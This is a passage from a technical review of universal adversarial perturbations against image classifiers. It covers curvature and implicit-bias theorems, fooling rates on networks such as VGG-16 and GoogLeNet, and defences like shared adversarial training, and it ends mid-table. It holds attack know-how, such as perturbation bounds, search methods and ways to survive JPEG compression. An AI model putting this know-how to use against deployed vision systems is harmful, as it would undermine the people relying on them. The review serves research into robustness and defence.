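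Deep networks may also violate the theorem's assumptions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observe that the normals of deep networks typically occupy more dimensions than there are labels, which makes the bound large, and they conclude that the flat model does not fully explain the vulnerability. With $m = 100$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\xi = 0$, the bound is 165 times the distance to the boundary. The flat model would have to hold out to that length, and there is little reason to expect this when a network's regions have complicated shapes.

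### Curved boundaries

Curvature removes the problem of signs. If an image is at a distance of 1 from a flat boundary, a perturbation that moves it sideways, parallel to the boundary, never reaches the boundary. But if the boundary is a circle of radius $R$ around the image, moving sideways from the same distance reaches it after a step of $\sqrt{2R-1}$, which is 4.4 for $R = 10$. The step works equally well to the left and to the right, so two images no longer need to have the same sign, as long as their boundaries bend around them along the same line.

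The curved theorem makes this precise. It assumes that a quadratic surface describes the boundary near each image, and that there is a subspace of $m$ dimensions along which the boundary bends this way. More exactly, if one draws a random direction from the subspace and slices the boundary along the plane that contains this direction and the image's normal, the curvature in that slice must be at least $\kappa$ with probability at least $1-\beta$, for almost every image. Then one fixed vector of length at most

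$$\rho = \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

changes the labels of a share of at least $1-\delta-\beta$ of images. The theorem places no condition on the normals, which may point anywhere.

With $\kappa = 0.1$, $m = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the curved bound is 5.6, against 165 for the flat theorem with the same $m$ and $\delta$. These are upper limits under different assumptions, so the ratio should not be taken literally. The flat bound grows with $m$ because the normals can point in more directions, while the curved bound shrinks because a random vector from a larger subspace is less likely to point back along an image's normal, away from the boundary.

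Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for such a subspace in LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels. They computed the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the boundary bends, at the boundary point nearest to each of 100 training images. They then averaged the 100 matrices and kept the directions with the greatest average curvature. Near 1,000 other photographs, the boundary was strongly curved along these directions in the way the theorem requires, as long as the subspace was small. The boundary was nearly flat along random directions.

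They then drew random vectors from the subspace and scaled them to a fifth of the length at which ordinary noise fools most images. These vectors fooled nearly 85 percent of the other photographs, more than vectors from the subspace of normals did. The 2016 algorithm needed at least 2,000 images to do about as well.

A random vector is as likely as its opposite, so if each fools 85 percent of images on average, at least 70 percent of images must change label in both directions. One flat boundary per image could not produce this. Flat boundaries on both sides of each image could, but the measured curvature makes curved boundaries the more likely explanation. The 2016 perturbations for CaffeNet and LeNet also lie along strongly curved directions, although the 2016 algorithm does not use curvature.

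The subspace would also explain why retraining helps so little and why perturbations transfer between networks. If almost any vector in it works, universal perturbations should be easy to find and quite different from one another, so retraining against a few should leave the rest effective. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained the network VGG-F with a pool of ten universal perturbations, and the fooling rate of a newly computed one fell only from 93.7 to 76.2 percent. Further rounds brought no improvement. The curved directions also overlap between networks, which gives a geometric reason for transfer. Directions found on CaffeNet were mostly curved the same way on VGG-16.

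The experiments support the theorem's assumption but don't establish it. The theorem requires a minimum curvature in nearly every slice for almost every image, but the LeNet test gives only averages. The quadratic description must also hold out to the full length of the perturbation, and second derivatives at one point are weak evidence about a boundary far away. The essay's claim about correlated orientations is also at least partly wrong, because boundaries that face in unrelated directions can still allow a universal perturbation if they curve along the same directions.

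### Directions that classify and directions that fool

Neither theorem explains why a network would have such directions. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) propose that the network uses them to recognise its classes. They applied the curvature method to one class at a time, for example to the boundary between "frog" and everything else on CIFAR-10. For each class they found directions that push almost any image into it, others that push images out of it, and a great many flat directions that have no effect.

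One of the frog directions looks like faint diamond-shaped stripes, and adding it to a picture of a deer makes the network answer "frog". Subtracting it has the same effect, because the score for "frog" rises on both sides of a central point. This is the behaviour one would expect from a boundary that curves around the image. The curves of score against distance also had nearly the same shape for different images, and differed mainly in height. Jetley and colleagues summarise this as

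$$F(x) \approx G(x_d) + H(x_\perp),$$

where $F$ is the score for the class, $x_d$ is the image's component along the direction $d$, and $x_\perp$ is the rest of the image. When this holds, the effect of moving along $d$ does not depend on the rest of the image at all. A deer and a lorry with the same component along $d$ gain the same amount of "frog" from the same perturbation. In terms of the linear model, their gradients agree completely along this line.

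Jetley and colleagues tested whether ordinary classification depends on the same directions. They projected each image onto a subspace spanned by a few of the most curved directions per class, then measured the network's accuracy on the projected images. In many cases, relatively few curved directions recovered most of the accuracy, while the same number of flat directions contributed little. Per-image and universal perturbations also lay mostly in the subspaces that were useful for classification. A per-image attack confined to other subspaces needed much larger perturbations.

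They conclude that a defence which suppresses these directions must reduce accuracy, and they illustrate this with the network AlexNet on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Shrinking each photograph from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging it again discards fine detail, including part of any perturbation. This lowered accuracy from 57.75 to 48.10 percent. It also lowered the share of photographs whose label changed under per-image perturbations from 100 to 41.65 percent, but those perturbations were computed for the original network and took no account of the resizing. Making them ten times as large raised the share to 88.30 percent, and they were still small compared with the photographs.

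These experiments are good evidence that networks that have already been trained rely on these directions, since removing them makes the networks perform worse. But they don't show that an accurate network has to rely on them, because a different training method might have found other features or combined the same ones in a more complex way. Jetley and colleagues accept this when they call for networks that use their features in a more insightful and probably more complicated way.

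### Why training would leave a shared weakness

In some simple settings one can prove that a robust network exists and that gradient training goes elsewhere. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, study networks with two layers,

$$N(x) = \sum_j v_j \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

where each term in the sum is one neuron. A neuron is active when $w_j \cdot x + b_j$ is positive and contributes nothing otherwise. The sign of $N(x)$ is the predicted label, $+1$ or $-1$.

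Many settings of the weights classify a given training set correctly. Training with a standard loss continues to adjust them after the last error has gone, and an earlier theorem describes where this leads. Apart from their overall scale, the weights approach a solution, or at least a stationary point, of the problem

$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i N(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

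Training therefore tends toward small weights that still give every example a margin of 1. Although a large margin makes a linear classifier robust, it can make a two-layer network less robust.

Vardi and colleagues give a small example. Take $d$ training inputs in $d$ dimensions, all perpendicular to each other and of length $\sqrt{d}$, half labelled $+1$ and half $-1$. One network that classifies them gives each input its own neuron, with $w_j = 2x_j/d$ and a bias of $-1$. The bias keeps each neuron inactive on the other training inputs, and fooling this network takes a perturbation of at least $\sqrt{d}/2$. A second network uses $w_j = x_j/d$ and no bias. It gives the same outputs on the training inputs with smaller weights, so it is better by the criterion above. But each training input now leaves all the other neurons exactly at their activation threshold. A small step from a positive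 input towards all the negative inputs at once slightly activates $d/2$ neurons, and their combined output outweighs that of the one positive neuron.

If $d$ is 10,000, every input has length 100. The network with biases withstands any perturbation shorter than 50. The network without biases goes from $+1$ to $-1$ under a perturbation of length 2.83, and the same vector works on all 5,000 positive inputs. A perturbation fitted to just one of them could be only about 0.01 percent shorter. One vector works on all of these inputs, even though they are perpendicular to one another, because the network has a set of neurons that can be used to change its output on any of them.

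The general theorem covers every network at which training of this kind can end, whatever its width and its starting weights. It gives a vector

$$z = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i,$$

with $\eta$ a positive number, such that $N(x_i - z) \le -1$ for every positive training example and $N(x_i + z) \ge 1$ for every negative one. With $m$ examples and classes of similar size, the length of $z$ is of order $\sqrt{d/m}$. A robust network for the same data would withstand perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$.

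Vardi and colleagues compare $z$ to a universal perturbation, but the attacker must subtract it from positive examples and add it to negative ones. The proof shows that subtracting $z$ never raises the network's output, so negative examples keep their label if the attacker subtracts it from every input. The network then assigns every training example the label $-1$. The fooling rate of the fixed vector $-z$ is therefore the share of positive examples, about half if the classes are balanced. As a targeted attack toward the label $-1$, the same vector succeeds on every training example.

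The theorem limits the number of training examples severely. If $p$ is the largest inner product, ignoring sign, between two different examples, it requires

$$m \le \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)}.$$

For random inputs, this allows on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor. If even one pair has a cosine similarity of 0.1, then $p = 0.1d$ and the theorem covers at most three examples. Photographs are far more alike than that. An extension applies the limit only to the examples that end up exactly on the margin, but their number can't be known before training.

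Experiments suggest that the effect also occurs outside the conditions the proof covers. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random inputs with 100 to 1,000 dimensions and up to $d^{1.5}$ examples, which is about 32,000 in the largest case. At least 92 percent of the examples ended up on or near the margin. A single vector, with its sign set by the class, changed the network's label for all of these examples, and its length was well below $\sqrt{d}$. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. The labels were random too, so the networks had no real pattern to learn and acquired a shared weak direction by memorising. However, the researchers trained the networks until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, long after training would stop in practice.

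These results concern training examples, whereas a universal perturbation has to work on new ones. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) covers new examples for data that come in clusters. Each of $k$ clusters has a single label and a centre of length $\sqrt{d}$, the centres are nearly perpendicular, and the examples scatter randomly around them. With at least $k\ln^2 d$ training examples, any network that training can end at classifies new examples correctly with high probability. The network is also vulnerable to a vector $z$ proportional to the sum of the centres, each multiplied by its label. For balanced classes the length of $z$ is of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, so a shorter perturbation is enough to fool the network when there are more clusters.

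The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of all the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label of $+1$ or $-1$. An example gets its score from its own cluster's centre, but a perturbation can move it a small step along each of the $k$ centres, and the effects on the score add up. A robust network has a neuron for each cluster and responds to only one centre at a time. Frei and colleagues prove that the trained networks, though not linear, are sensitive to many clusters at once, as the linear classifier is.

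The attacked input in this theorem is $x - yz$, where $y$ is the example's label, so the perturbation again changes sign with the class. It is more universal than most perturbations in another respect, because it depends on the distribution of the data and not on the network, so the same direction works against every network that training could produce. The data alone don't cause the weakness, because with very tight clusters, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example would withstand perturbations of order $\sqrt{d}$.

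How tight the clusters must be depends on the number of dimensions, and for realistic images they must be very tight. If the scatter in each pixel value is the largest the theorem ever allows, a cluster is about as wide as its centre's distance from the origin, and 150,528 dimensions are too few for the theorem to cover even two clusters. If the centres are exactly perpendicular, 388 from the origin, and examples lie about 1 from their centre, the theorem covers about 300 clusters. The constants in such proofs are rarely the best possible, so the effect may well extend further, but photographs with the same ImageNet label differ from one another far more than these clusters allow.

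## Measurements of size and success rate

A single perturbation used on many images cannot work better than perturbations made separately for each image, but it may be only slightly worse or much worse. Experiments on CaffeNet from 2016 give a first estimate of how much larger it must be.

### How much larger a shared perturbation is

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared their universal perturbation with random noise, which by their estimate needs a norm of roughly 20,000 to fool the classifier on most ImageNet photographs. The estimate is $\sqrt{d}$ times an image's distance from the decision boundary, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. The distance from the boundary is also the length of the smallest per-image perturbation, so dividing by the square root gives that length:

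$$\frac{20{,}000}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx \frac{20{,}000}{388} \approx 52.$$

The universal perturbation had an L2 norm of 2,000.

| Perturbation | L2 norm | Share of an average image's norm | Typical change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest per-image | 52 | 0.1 percent | 0.13 |
| Universal | 2,000 | 4 percent | 5 |
| Random noise | 20,000 | 40 percent | 52 |

By this estimate, sharing makes the perturbation about 40 times as long, yet it is still only a tenth as long as random noise would have to be. (In the linear model, a factor of 40 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.0006 between gradients.)

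The factor of 40 could be off in either direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose the norm of 2,000 in advance, and a shorter perturbation might work as well. But theirs fools about 85 percent of images, and fooling the rest would take a longer one. The square-root rule holds only up to a constant factor, so the 20,000 is an estimate too. The strongest evidence is the comparison at equal length, where the universal perturbation fools 85 percent of images and a random vector fools 10 percent.

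A perturbation of size 52 is also too small for most attackers to use. Spread evenly, it changes each pixel value by 0.13, and an image file that stores whole numbers would round that away. A practical per-image perturbation has to be somewhat larger, which narrows the gap in size between it and a universal one.

The difference looks much smaller in the L-infinity norm. Shafahi and colleagues note in *Universal Adversarial Training* that universal attacks on ImageNet typically use a bound of 10, five times the bound of 2 that is often enough for untargeted per-image attacks to degrade an ordinary classifier considerably. But a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 2 has an L2 norm of 776, about fifteen times that of the smallest per-image perturbation, so the bound of 2 also allows much larger perturbations than a per-image attack needs.

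Mummadi used a binary search between 0 and 255 to find the smallest L-infinity bound at which universal and per-image perturbations each succeed on the same task. The network labels every pixel of a street photograph as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The attacker wants it to return the label map of one particular other street, whatever the photograph shows, and succeeds if at least 95 percent of the pixels match that map. For a network with ordinary training, the universal perturbation needed a bound of about 20, roughly seven times the bound of about 3 that per-image perturbations needed.

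This is the fairest of the three comparisons, because the network, the target and the test of success are the same for both attacks. But the search may not have found the smallest possible perturbations, and Mummadi tested the universal one on only 16 photographs. In all three comparisons, a shared perturbation must be larger than one made for a single image, by a factor that ranges from roughly five to forty.

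### Success on images outside the base set

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed perturbations on 10,000 photographs and tested them on the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. The table shows their fooling rates on the validation set, in percent. The last column shows the rates that Yan and Tian list for Liu and colleagues' 2023 gradient-aggregation method.

| Network | 2016 method, L2 bound of 2,000 | 2016 method, L-infinity bound of 10 | Gradient aggregation, L-infinity bound of 10 |
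|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6 | 93.3 | 97.4 (on AlexNet, a close relative) |
| VGG-F | 87.0 | 93.7 | – |
| VGG-16 | 90.3 | 78.3 | 98.4 |
| VGG-19 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 97.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0 | 78.9 | 92.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5 | 84.0 | 94.0 |

The 2016 perturbations did almost as well on new photographs as on the ones used to compute them. The largest drop was 2.4 points, on VGG-19 with the L2 bound. So once a perturbation works on 10,000 images, its success rate falls very little on all the others, and most of the loss from using one perturbation for many images must occur as the base set grows from one image to a few thousand.

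On some networks, the success rate has risen a lot since 2016. On VGG-16 it rose by 20 points at the same bound, so much of the apparent unreliability of early universal perturbations was due to the search method. The choice of optimiser alone can make a larger difference. When Shafahi and colleagues attacked one network on CIFAR-10 using the same bound and images, its accuracy was 43 percent under the perturbation found with plain gradient steps but only about 13 percent under those found with three other optimisers.

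Universal attacks look similarly strong when measured by accuracy rather than the fooling rate. With 5,000 base images and a bound of 10, one universal perturbation lowered VGG-16's accuracy on new photographs from 70.9 to 22.5 percent, a net loss of about two thirds of the images it had classified correctly. The 2016 method, with the same images and number of passes, lowered it to 36.0 percent.

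The number of images the base set needs depends on the method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30 percent of new photographs with a base set of 500 images, half the number of labels. Yan and Tian give only 17 percent for the same method, network and number of images, so the result must be sensitive to details of the set-up. With 500 images, they also list 42 percent for ordinary sign steps and 68 percent for gradient aggregation. Shafahi and colleagues varied the size of the base set for Inception-V3, a later relative of GoogLeNet, and found that the attack became much stronger once there were more images than labels. They made more passes over the smaller sets, so the weaker results on those sets are unlikely to be due to too few gradient steps.

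A base set need not contain every class, however. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) attacked a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They fitted a perturbation to images from only five of the classes. It lowered accuracy from 65 to 2 percent on those five, and from 70 to 17 percent on the other 95, whose images were not used to compute it.

Zhang and colleagues wanted a stealthier perturbation that would lower accuracy on the five chosen classes without affecting the others, and they had to add a second loss that penalised changes to those other classes. The best compromise among the sampling schemes they compared lowered accuracy by 49 points on the chosen classes and still by 17 on the others. On this network, a perturbation that works on many kinds of image seems easier to find than one that works on only a few. This fits the idea that the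 weakness belongs to the network as a whole, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that each class has its own.

A universal perturbation loses more of its effect on a new network than on new images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested each of their perturbations on the five networks it was not computed for, and the fooling rates ranged from 39 to 74 percent. The highest rates were between networks of similar design, such as VGG-19 and VGG-16. The perturbation computed for CaffeNet had a fooling rate of 93 percent on CaffeNet and 40 percent on VGG-16. That is a serious loss for an attacker who does not know which network is in use, though 40 percent is still high for a fixed pattern that most people would not notice.

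Processing the image can also weaken the attack. Yan and Tian's perturbation for VGG-16 fooled the network on 93 percent of photographs, but on only 49 percent after strong JPEG compression. For AlexNet, the same compression lowered the rate only from 94 to 86 percent. Their method does not account for compression, but an attacker who expected it could include it in the average, as patch makers do with positions and angles.

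### Dominant labels and chosen labels

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their untargeted perturbations sent most images to a few dominant labels. They illustrated this for GoogLeNet with a graph that had one point for each label, and an arrow from label $i$ to label $j$ if the perturbation made the network classify most images of class $i$ as $j$. The graph had separate clusters, and in each one nearly all the arrows led to a single label. They suggest that these dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of images, which makes them easy to reach from almost anywhere.

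Mummadi found an even more extreme case on a 200-label version of ImageNet, where the undefended network gave nearly every perturbed image the same wrong label. In Yan and Tian's printed examples, VGG-19 similarly labels four of the six perturbed photographs "brain coral".

An untargeted universal attack is therefore close to a targeted one in which the search picks the target. This gives it a considerable advantage over an attack that must produce a particular label, because the search can settle on whichever label is easiest to produce. Targeted attacks at the same bound should succeed less often, and published rates suggest that they do.

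Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, computed targeted perturbations for eight randomly chosen labels on each of several networks. The table gives the average targeted success rates, in percent, for the three main ImageNet networks.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign steps on averaged gradients | 59.4 | 48.4 | 28.1 |
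| A second network trained to produce the perturbation | 51.2 | 39.3 | 46.0 |
| DF-UAP, a method from 2020 | 71.4 | 70.1 | 58.4 |
| Gradient aggregation | 72.2 | 80.6 | 64.0 |

Gradient aggregation had success rates of 98 percent on VGG-19 and 92 percent on GoogLeNet when any change of label counted, compared with 81 and 64 percent when the perturbation had to produce a chosen label. The two sets of figures come from different experiments, so the differences of 17 and 28 points only roughly indicate how much harder it is to force a chosen label. Even 64 percent is substantial, because there are 1,000 labels and a perturbation with no effect would almost never produce the chosen one.

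Networks with fewer labels can be easier to steer toward a chosen label. With DF-UAP, the targeted success rate was 93 percent on a CIFAR-10 network and 99.7 percent on a network that reads the American Sign Language alphabet. But it was only 78 percent on a satellite-image network that also has few labels, so the number of labels doesn't fully explain the differences.

All the networks in these two 2025 papers are convolutional, meaning that they scan the image with small filters, and their designs date from 2012 to 2018. Neither paper's main results include vision transformers, a newer kind of network that cuts the image into squares and relates them to one another. The rates above may therefore not hold for newer designs.

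### Training against universal perturbations

The obvious defence is to add universal perturbations to the training images and keep the correct labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained VGG-F this way, with little success. The first round lowered the fooling rate to 76.2 percent, but when they computed ten more perturbations for the retrained network and trained it again, the rate rose to 80.0 percent.

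Mummadi suggests that the network overfitted to a fixed pool of ten perturbations, learning to ignore those while remaining vulnerable to others. If so, the perturbations have to change along with the network, but computing a full universal perturbation at every training step would take far too long.

There are two ways around this. Shafahi and colleagues keep a single perturbation throughout training and alternate between a gradient step that improves the weights and one that strengthens the perturbation. Mummadi and colleagues compute a new perturbation for each small group of images in a training batch. They call this shared adversarial training, because the standard defence, adversarial training, gives every training image its own perturbation.

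The results suggest that a single perturbation updated in small steps can keep up fairly well with the changing weights, which Mummadi doubted. A newly computed universal attack lowered the accuracy of an ordinary AlexNet from 56.4 to 3.9 percent, but lowered that of an AlexNet trained by the alternating method only from 49.5 to 42.0 percent. The alternating method reduced accuracy on clean images by about 7 points. ResNet-101, a larger network, had 74 percent accuracy under attack with this training and 7 percent without it.

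Mummadi measured how large a perturbation must be to make the network wrong on at least 75 percent of images. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the L-infinity bound was 14.9. Shared adversarial training raised this to 22.7 with no loss of accuracy on clean images, and to 44.1 with a loss of about 3 points. On the 200-label version of ImageNet, it raised the bound from 8.4 to 25.6 with a loss of about 5 points. Perturbations of that size are plainly visible. Even standard adversarial training, which never uses a shared perturbation, worked well on CIFAR-10, with a bound only about 5 lower than that of shared adversarial training at equal accuracy.

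These results are evidence against the view that universal perturbations are a permanent feature of deep networks. The 2016 retraining failed at least in large part because of how it was done. Networks of the same general kind can learn to withstand small universal perturbations while losing only a few points of accuracy.

More recent defences try to do this with little computation, for networks that someone else has trained. Sun and colleagues found that a universal perturbation concentrates activity in a few neurons of the deeper layers, which then dominate the prediction. They alter a small set of clean images to produce the same concentration, and train the network to label them correctly. Across seven networks, the average targeted success rate fell from 79 to 3 percent, and accuracy on clean images fell by 2 points. TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, reduced the success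 rate to 2 percent in their tests but lowered accuracy by 11 points.

The 3 percent figure comes from perturbations that Sun and colleagues computed for the original networks and then tested on the repaired ones. An attacker with access to the repaired network would compute new perturbations, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did in 2016 and Shafahi and colleagues did for AlexNet. The repair disables existing perturbations, but it could be much less effective against new ones.

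### Both attacks at the same bound

At a bound of 10, a single shared perturbation fools VGG-16 on 98 percent of images, which is the best evidence that sharing does not make exploits unreliable. Making a separate perturbation for each image could raise the fooling rate by at most 2 points on VGG-16 and 3 points on AlexNet and VGG-19. Limiting an attacker to one perturbation therefore gives ordinary classifiers of this kind practically no protection.

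But a test in which both attacks nearly always succeed cannot show much difference between them. The difference should appear at smaller bounds, or on networks that are harder to fool. Shafahi and colleagues tested the second case by training the same type of network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and attacking each version with an L-infinity bound of 8. The table gives accuracy in percent, so a low number means a successful attack.

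| Training | Clean images | Universal attack | Per-image attack, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, one-step perturbations | 91.4 | 51.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, seven-step perturbations | 87.3 | 86.1 | 45.8 |
| Universal | 93.5 | 91.8 | 17.2 |

On the ordinary network, the universal attack is nearly as destructive as the per-image one. On the network trained with seven-step perturbations, it lowers accuracy by only about 1 point, while per-image attacks lower it by 41. This strongly supports the second claim for that network. The effectiveness lost by using one perturbation for many images evidently varies, and it seems to be greatest where training has already removed the easiest weaknesses.

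The second row shows that a weak attack can give misleading results. This network had been trained against one-step perturbations, and its accuracy was 95.2 percent when Shafahi and colleagues attacked it with one-step perturbations made for each image. The universal attack cut that to 51.0 percent. The best per-image attack is still at least as strong as the best universal attack, but a single step is a very poor way to search for perturbations on this network. With 20 steps, the per-image attack succeeded every time. A better universal attack might also lower the 86.1 percent in the third row.

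These comparisons date from 2018 and use small images. Shafahi and colleagues could not repeat them on ImageNet, because no ImageNet network at the time could resist untargeted per-image attacks with a bound as large as 10.

The table makes a similar comparison by size for Mummadi's street photographs. It gives the smallest L-infinity bound found for each attack on networks trained in three different ways.

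| Training | Per-image attack | Universal attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 3 | 20 | about 7 |
| Standard adversarial | 11 | 62.5 | about 6 |
| Shared adversarial | 5.9 | 111.7 | about 19 |

Standard adversarial training made the perturbations needed for both attacks several times larger but left the ratio between their sizes roughly the same. This is compatible with the CIFAR-10 results, where the same kind of training seemed to weaken the universal attack far more. A steady ratio in size can produce a large difference in success rate, depending on where the experimenter sets the bound. If one attack needs a bound of 11 and the other needs 62.5, the first will mostly succeed and the second will mostly fail at any bound in between.

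Only shared adversarial training changed the ratio between the sizes that universal and per-image perturbations need. Compared with standard adversarial training, it nearly doubled the size a universal perturbation needs but halved the size a per-image one needs. Universal training on CIFAR-10 had a similar effect, with 91.8 percent accuracy under universal attack and 17.2 percent under per-image attack. A network can thus be well defended against universal attacks but quite vulnerable to per-image ones, which suggests that a universal perturbation is not just a larger version of a per-image one.

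Mummadi's explanation is that a per-image attack can both add traces of the target scene and erase parts of the real scene, such as the edges of a windowsill. A universal perturbation cannot erase edges because it is fixed before anyone knows where they will be. It can only add, so it has to add more, and training against it teaches the network to resist additions but doesn't help it cope with erasure.

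## Experiments on what universal perturbations look like and contain

If a universal perturbation can only add something to an image, it may be possible to see what it adds. Park and colleagues came closest to a controlled test. They made universal and per-image perturbations with the same kind of search, the same target labels and the same size bound, so the main difference was whether one perturbation had to work on many images.

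They trained their main classifier, a fairly small convolutional network called ResNet-18, on the ten-label version of ImageNet. Each label, such as "bird" or "truck", combines six of the original classes. The network labels 95.7 percent of ordinary test photographs correctly. The L2 bound was 6.0 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. This equals 1,530 on a scale from 0 to 255, a little tighter than the 2,000 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used.

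### Shapes in the magnified patterns

All ten universal perturbations contained something recognisable when magnified, including the heads of cats and dogs, the outlines of cars and trucks, an insect and some mushrooms. Similar shapes appeared under an L-infinity bound, on a second type of network (VGG11), and on the full ImageNet, though for the full ImageNet Park and colleagues hand-picked the classes with the clearest patterns. On CIFAR-10, the search sometimes failed for "bird" and "cat", and the resulting patterns had no recognisable content.

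Park and colleagues tested whether the network responds to the bird visible in a perturbation or to the texture around it. They cut 64 patches of 80 by 80 pixels from random places in the perturbation, added each patch on its own to the test images, and measured its targeted success rate. Patches from an L2 perturbation vary widely in strength, so they scaled them all up to the norm of the strongest before adding them to the images. The patches with the highest success rates also looked most like the target.

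Under an L-infinity bound, the unrecognisable areas had about the same norm as the recognisable ones but did little on their own. The success rate still fell when Park and colleagues blanked out the unrecognisable areas or replaced them with copies of the best patch. These areas therefore add to the effect of the rest, and a person who looks only at the recognisable areas misses part of the exploit.

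The weak point of this test is that the researchers judged the likeness themselves, by eye and knowing the target, without a panel of viewers or a score.

### Shifting the pattern

Park and colleagues also shifted perturbations horizontally and vertically relative to the photograph, wrapping whatever passed one edge around to the opposite edge. They computed a per-image perturbation for each of 256 test photographs and tested it on that photograph at many offsets. When the shift exceeded eight pixels, the success rate fell to 10 percent, the chance level with ten labels. Universal perturbations on the same photographs lost some of their effect but still worked well above chance.

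The researchers count this as a second human-like property, because people recognise an object wherever it appears in a scene. But their own appendix gives an argument that makes no use of human vision. Let $T$ be a shift and $\delta$ a universal perturbation. Shifted photographs are still ordinary photographs, so $\delta$ should work on $T(x)$ as well as on $x$. If the network mostly ignores shifts, it gives $T(x)+\delta$ the same label as

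$$T^{-1}\left(T(x)+\delta\right) = x + T^{-1}(\delta),$$

so the shifted pattern $T^{-1}(\delta)$ must work on $x$. A universal perturbation made entirely of meaningless texture would pass the shift test for the same reason. The test is therefore good evidence that per-image perturbations depend on exact alignment with their image, but weak evidence that universal ones have human-like content.

Park and colleagues expect the same tolerance for any change that leaves the population of photographs unchanged. That should include mirroring but not large rotations, which may partly explain why Athalye and colleagues found that universal perturbations were not inherently robust to transformations.

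### What a new network can learn from perturbations

A perturbation that looks like noise to a person could still contain patterns that matter for recognising objects. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave this idea a precise form. For a task with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, they define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

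$$\mathbb{E}\left[y f(x)\right] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has applied the worst allowed perturbation to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature agrees with the correct label on average, but an attacker can make it favour the wrong one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one feature has an average agreement of 0.8 with the label, another has 0.3, and the attacker can lower either by 0.5. The first falls to 0.3 and still favours the correct label, while the second is non-robust because it falls to −0.2. Training for accuracy alone rewards a network for using both.

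Ilyas and colleagues devised the relabelling experiment, which Park and colleagues later ran on pairs of images, to test whether per-image perturbations contain non-robust features. They used an existing network to perturb photographs towards random labels, trained a new network on the perturbed photographs with those labels, and tested it on ordinary photographs.

Most of the random labels look wrong to a person, such as "boat" for a photograph of a dog. Because the labels were chosen at random, only the perturbation helps predict the label, and the object in the photograph does not. The second network still reached good accuracy on ordinary photographs, which it could not have done by learning mere quirks of the first network. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that real members of the target class also have. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports a successful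 replication.

Park and colleagues ran the same experiment with universal perturbations. To save computing time, they used one universal perturbation for a whole batch of images. They left out images on which the perturbation failed, and cut the per-image dataset to a similar size. The table gives the new network's accuracy on ordinary photographs, where guessing would score 10%.

| Photographs and size bound | Trained on per-image perturbations | Trained on universal perturbations |
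|---|---|---|
| Ten-label ImageNet, L2 bound of 6.0 | 74.5 | 23.2 |
| Ten-label ImageNet, L-infinity bound of 8 out of 255 | 78.7 | 26.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 bound of 1.0 | 64.3 | 23.3 |

A network thus learns much more about real birds from perturbations that look like noise than from perturbations with a visible bird in them. One possible reason is that when hundreds of photographs share a pattern, the new network can do well in training by memorising it, without learning anything else about birds. Park and colleagues tested this by using more distinct universal perturbations, and accuracy rose only marginally. That counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because they also found that repeated searches for one target give similar-looking patterns.

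An accuracy of 23 percent is so low that one may doubt whether universal perturbations contain any non-robust features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain how robust features could produce a result like this. Suppose a robust feature has the value 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a small perturbation can change it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out unrelated to the label. The perturbation then moves it slightly towards the label every time, and a new network can learn from that slight correlation, an effect known as robust feature leakage.

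The remedy is to choose the target by a fixed rule instead of at random, for example by labeling every dog as a bird and every bird as an insect. Robust features then strongly indicate the original class, and a network that relies on them will fail on ordinary photographs. When Park and colleagues did this with universal perturbations under the L-infinity bound, accuracy dropped from 26.5 to 19.1 percent, still above the 10 percent expected from guessing.

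As a second check, they trained only a linear classifier on features from existing networks. It recognised 36.9 percent of ordinary photographs when the features came from an ordinary network, and 22.3 percent when they came from an adversarially trained one. They conclude that leakage occurs but cannot account for everything. The evidence supports this, although 22.3 percent is close to the 26.5 percent reached by a network trained from scratch, so leakage could account for a good part of the little that networks learn from universal perturbations.

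### From one image to 256

Park and colleagues then repeated the relabelling experiment with larger and larger values of $K$, the number of images in the base set.

| Images sharing one perturbation ($K$) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
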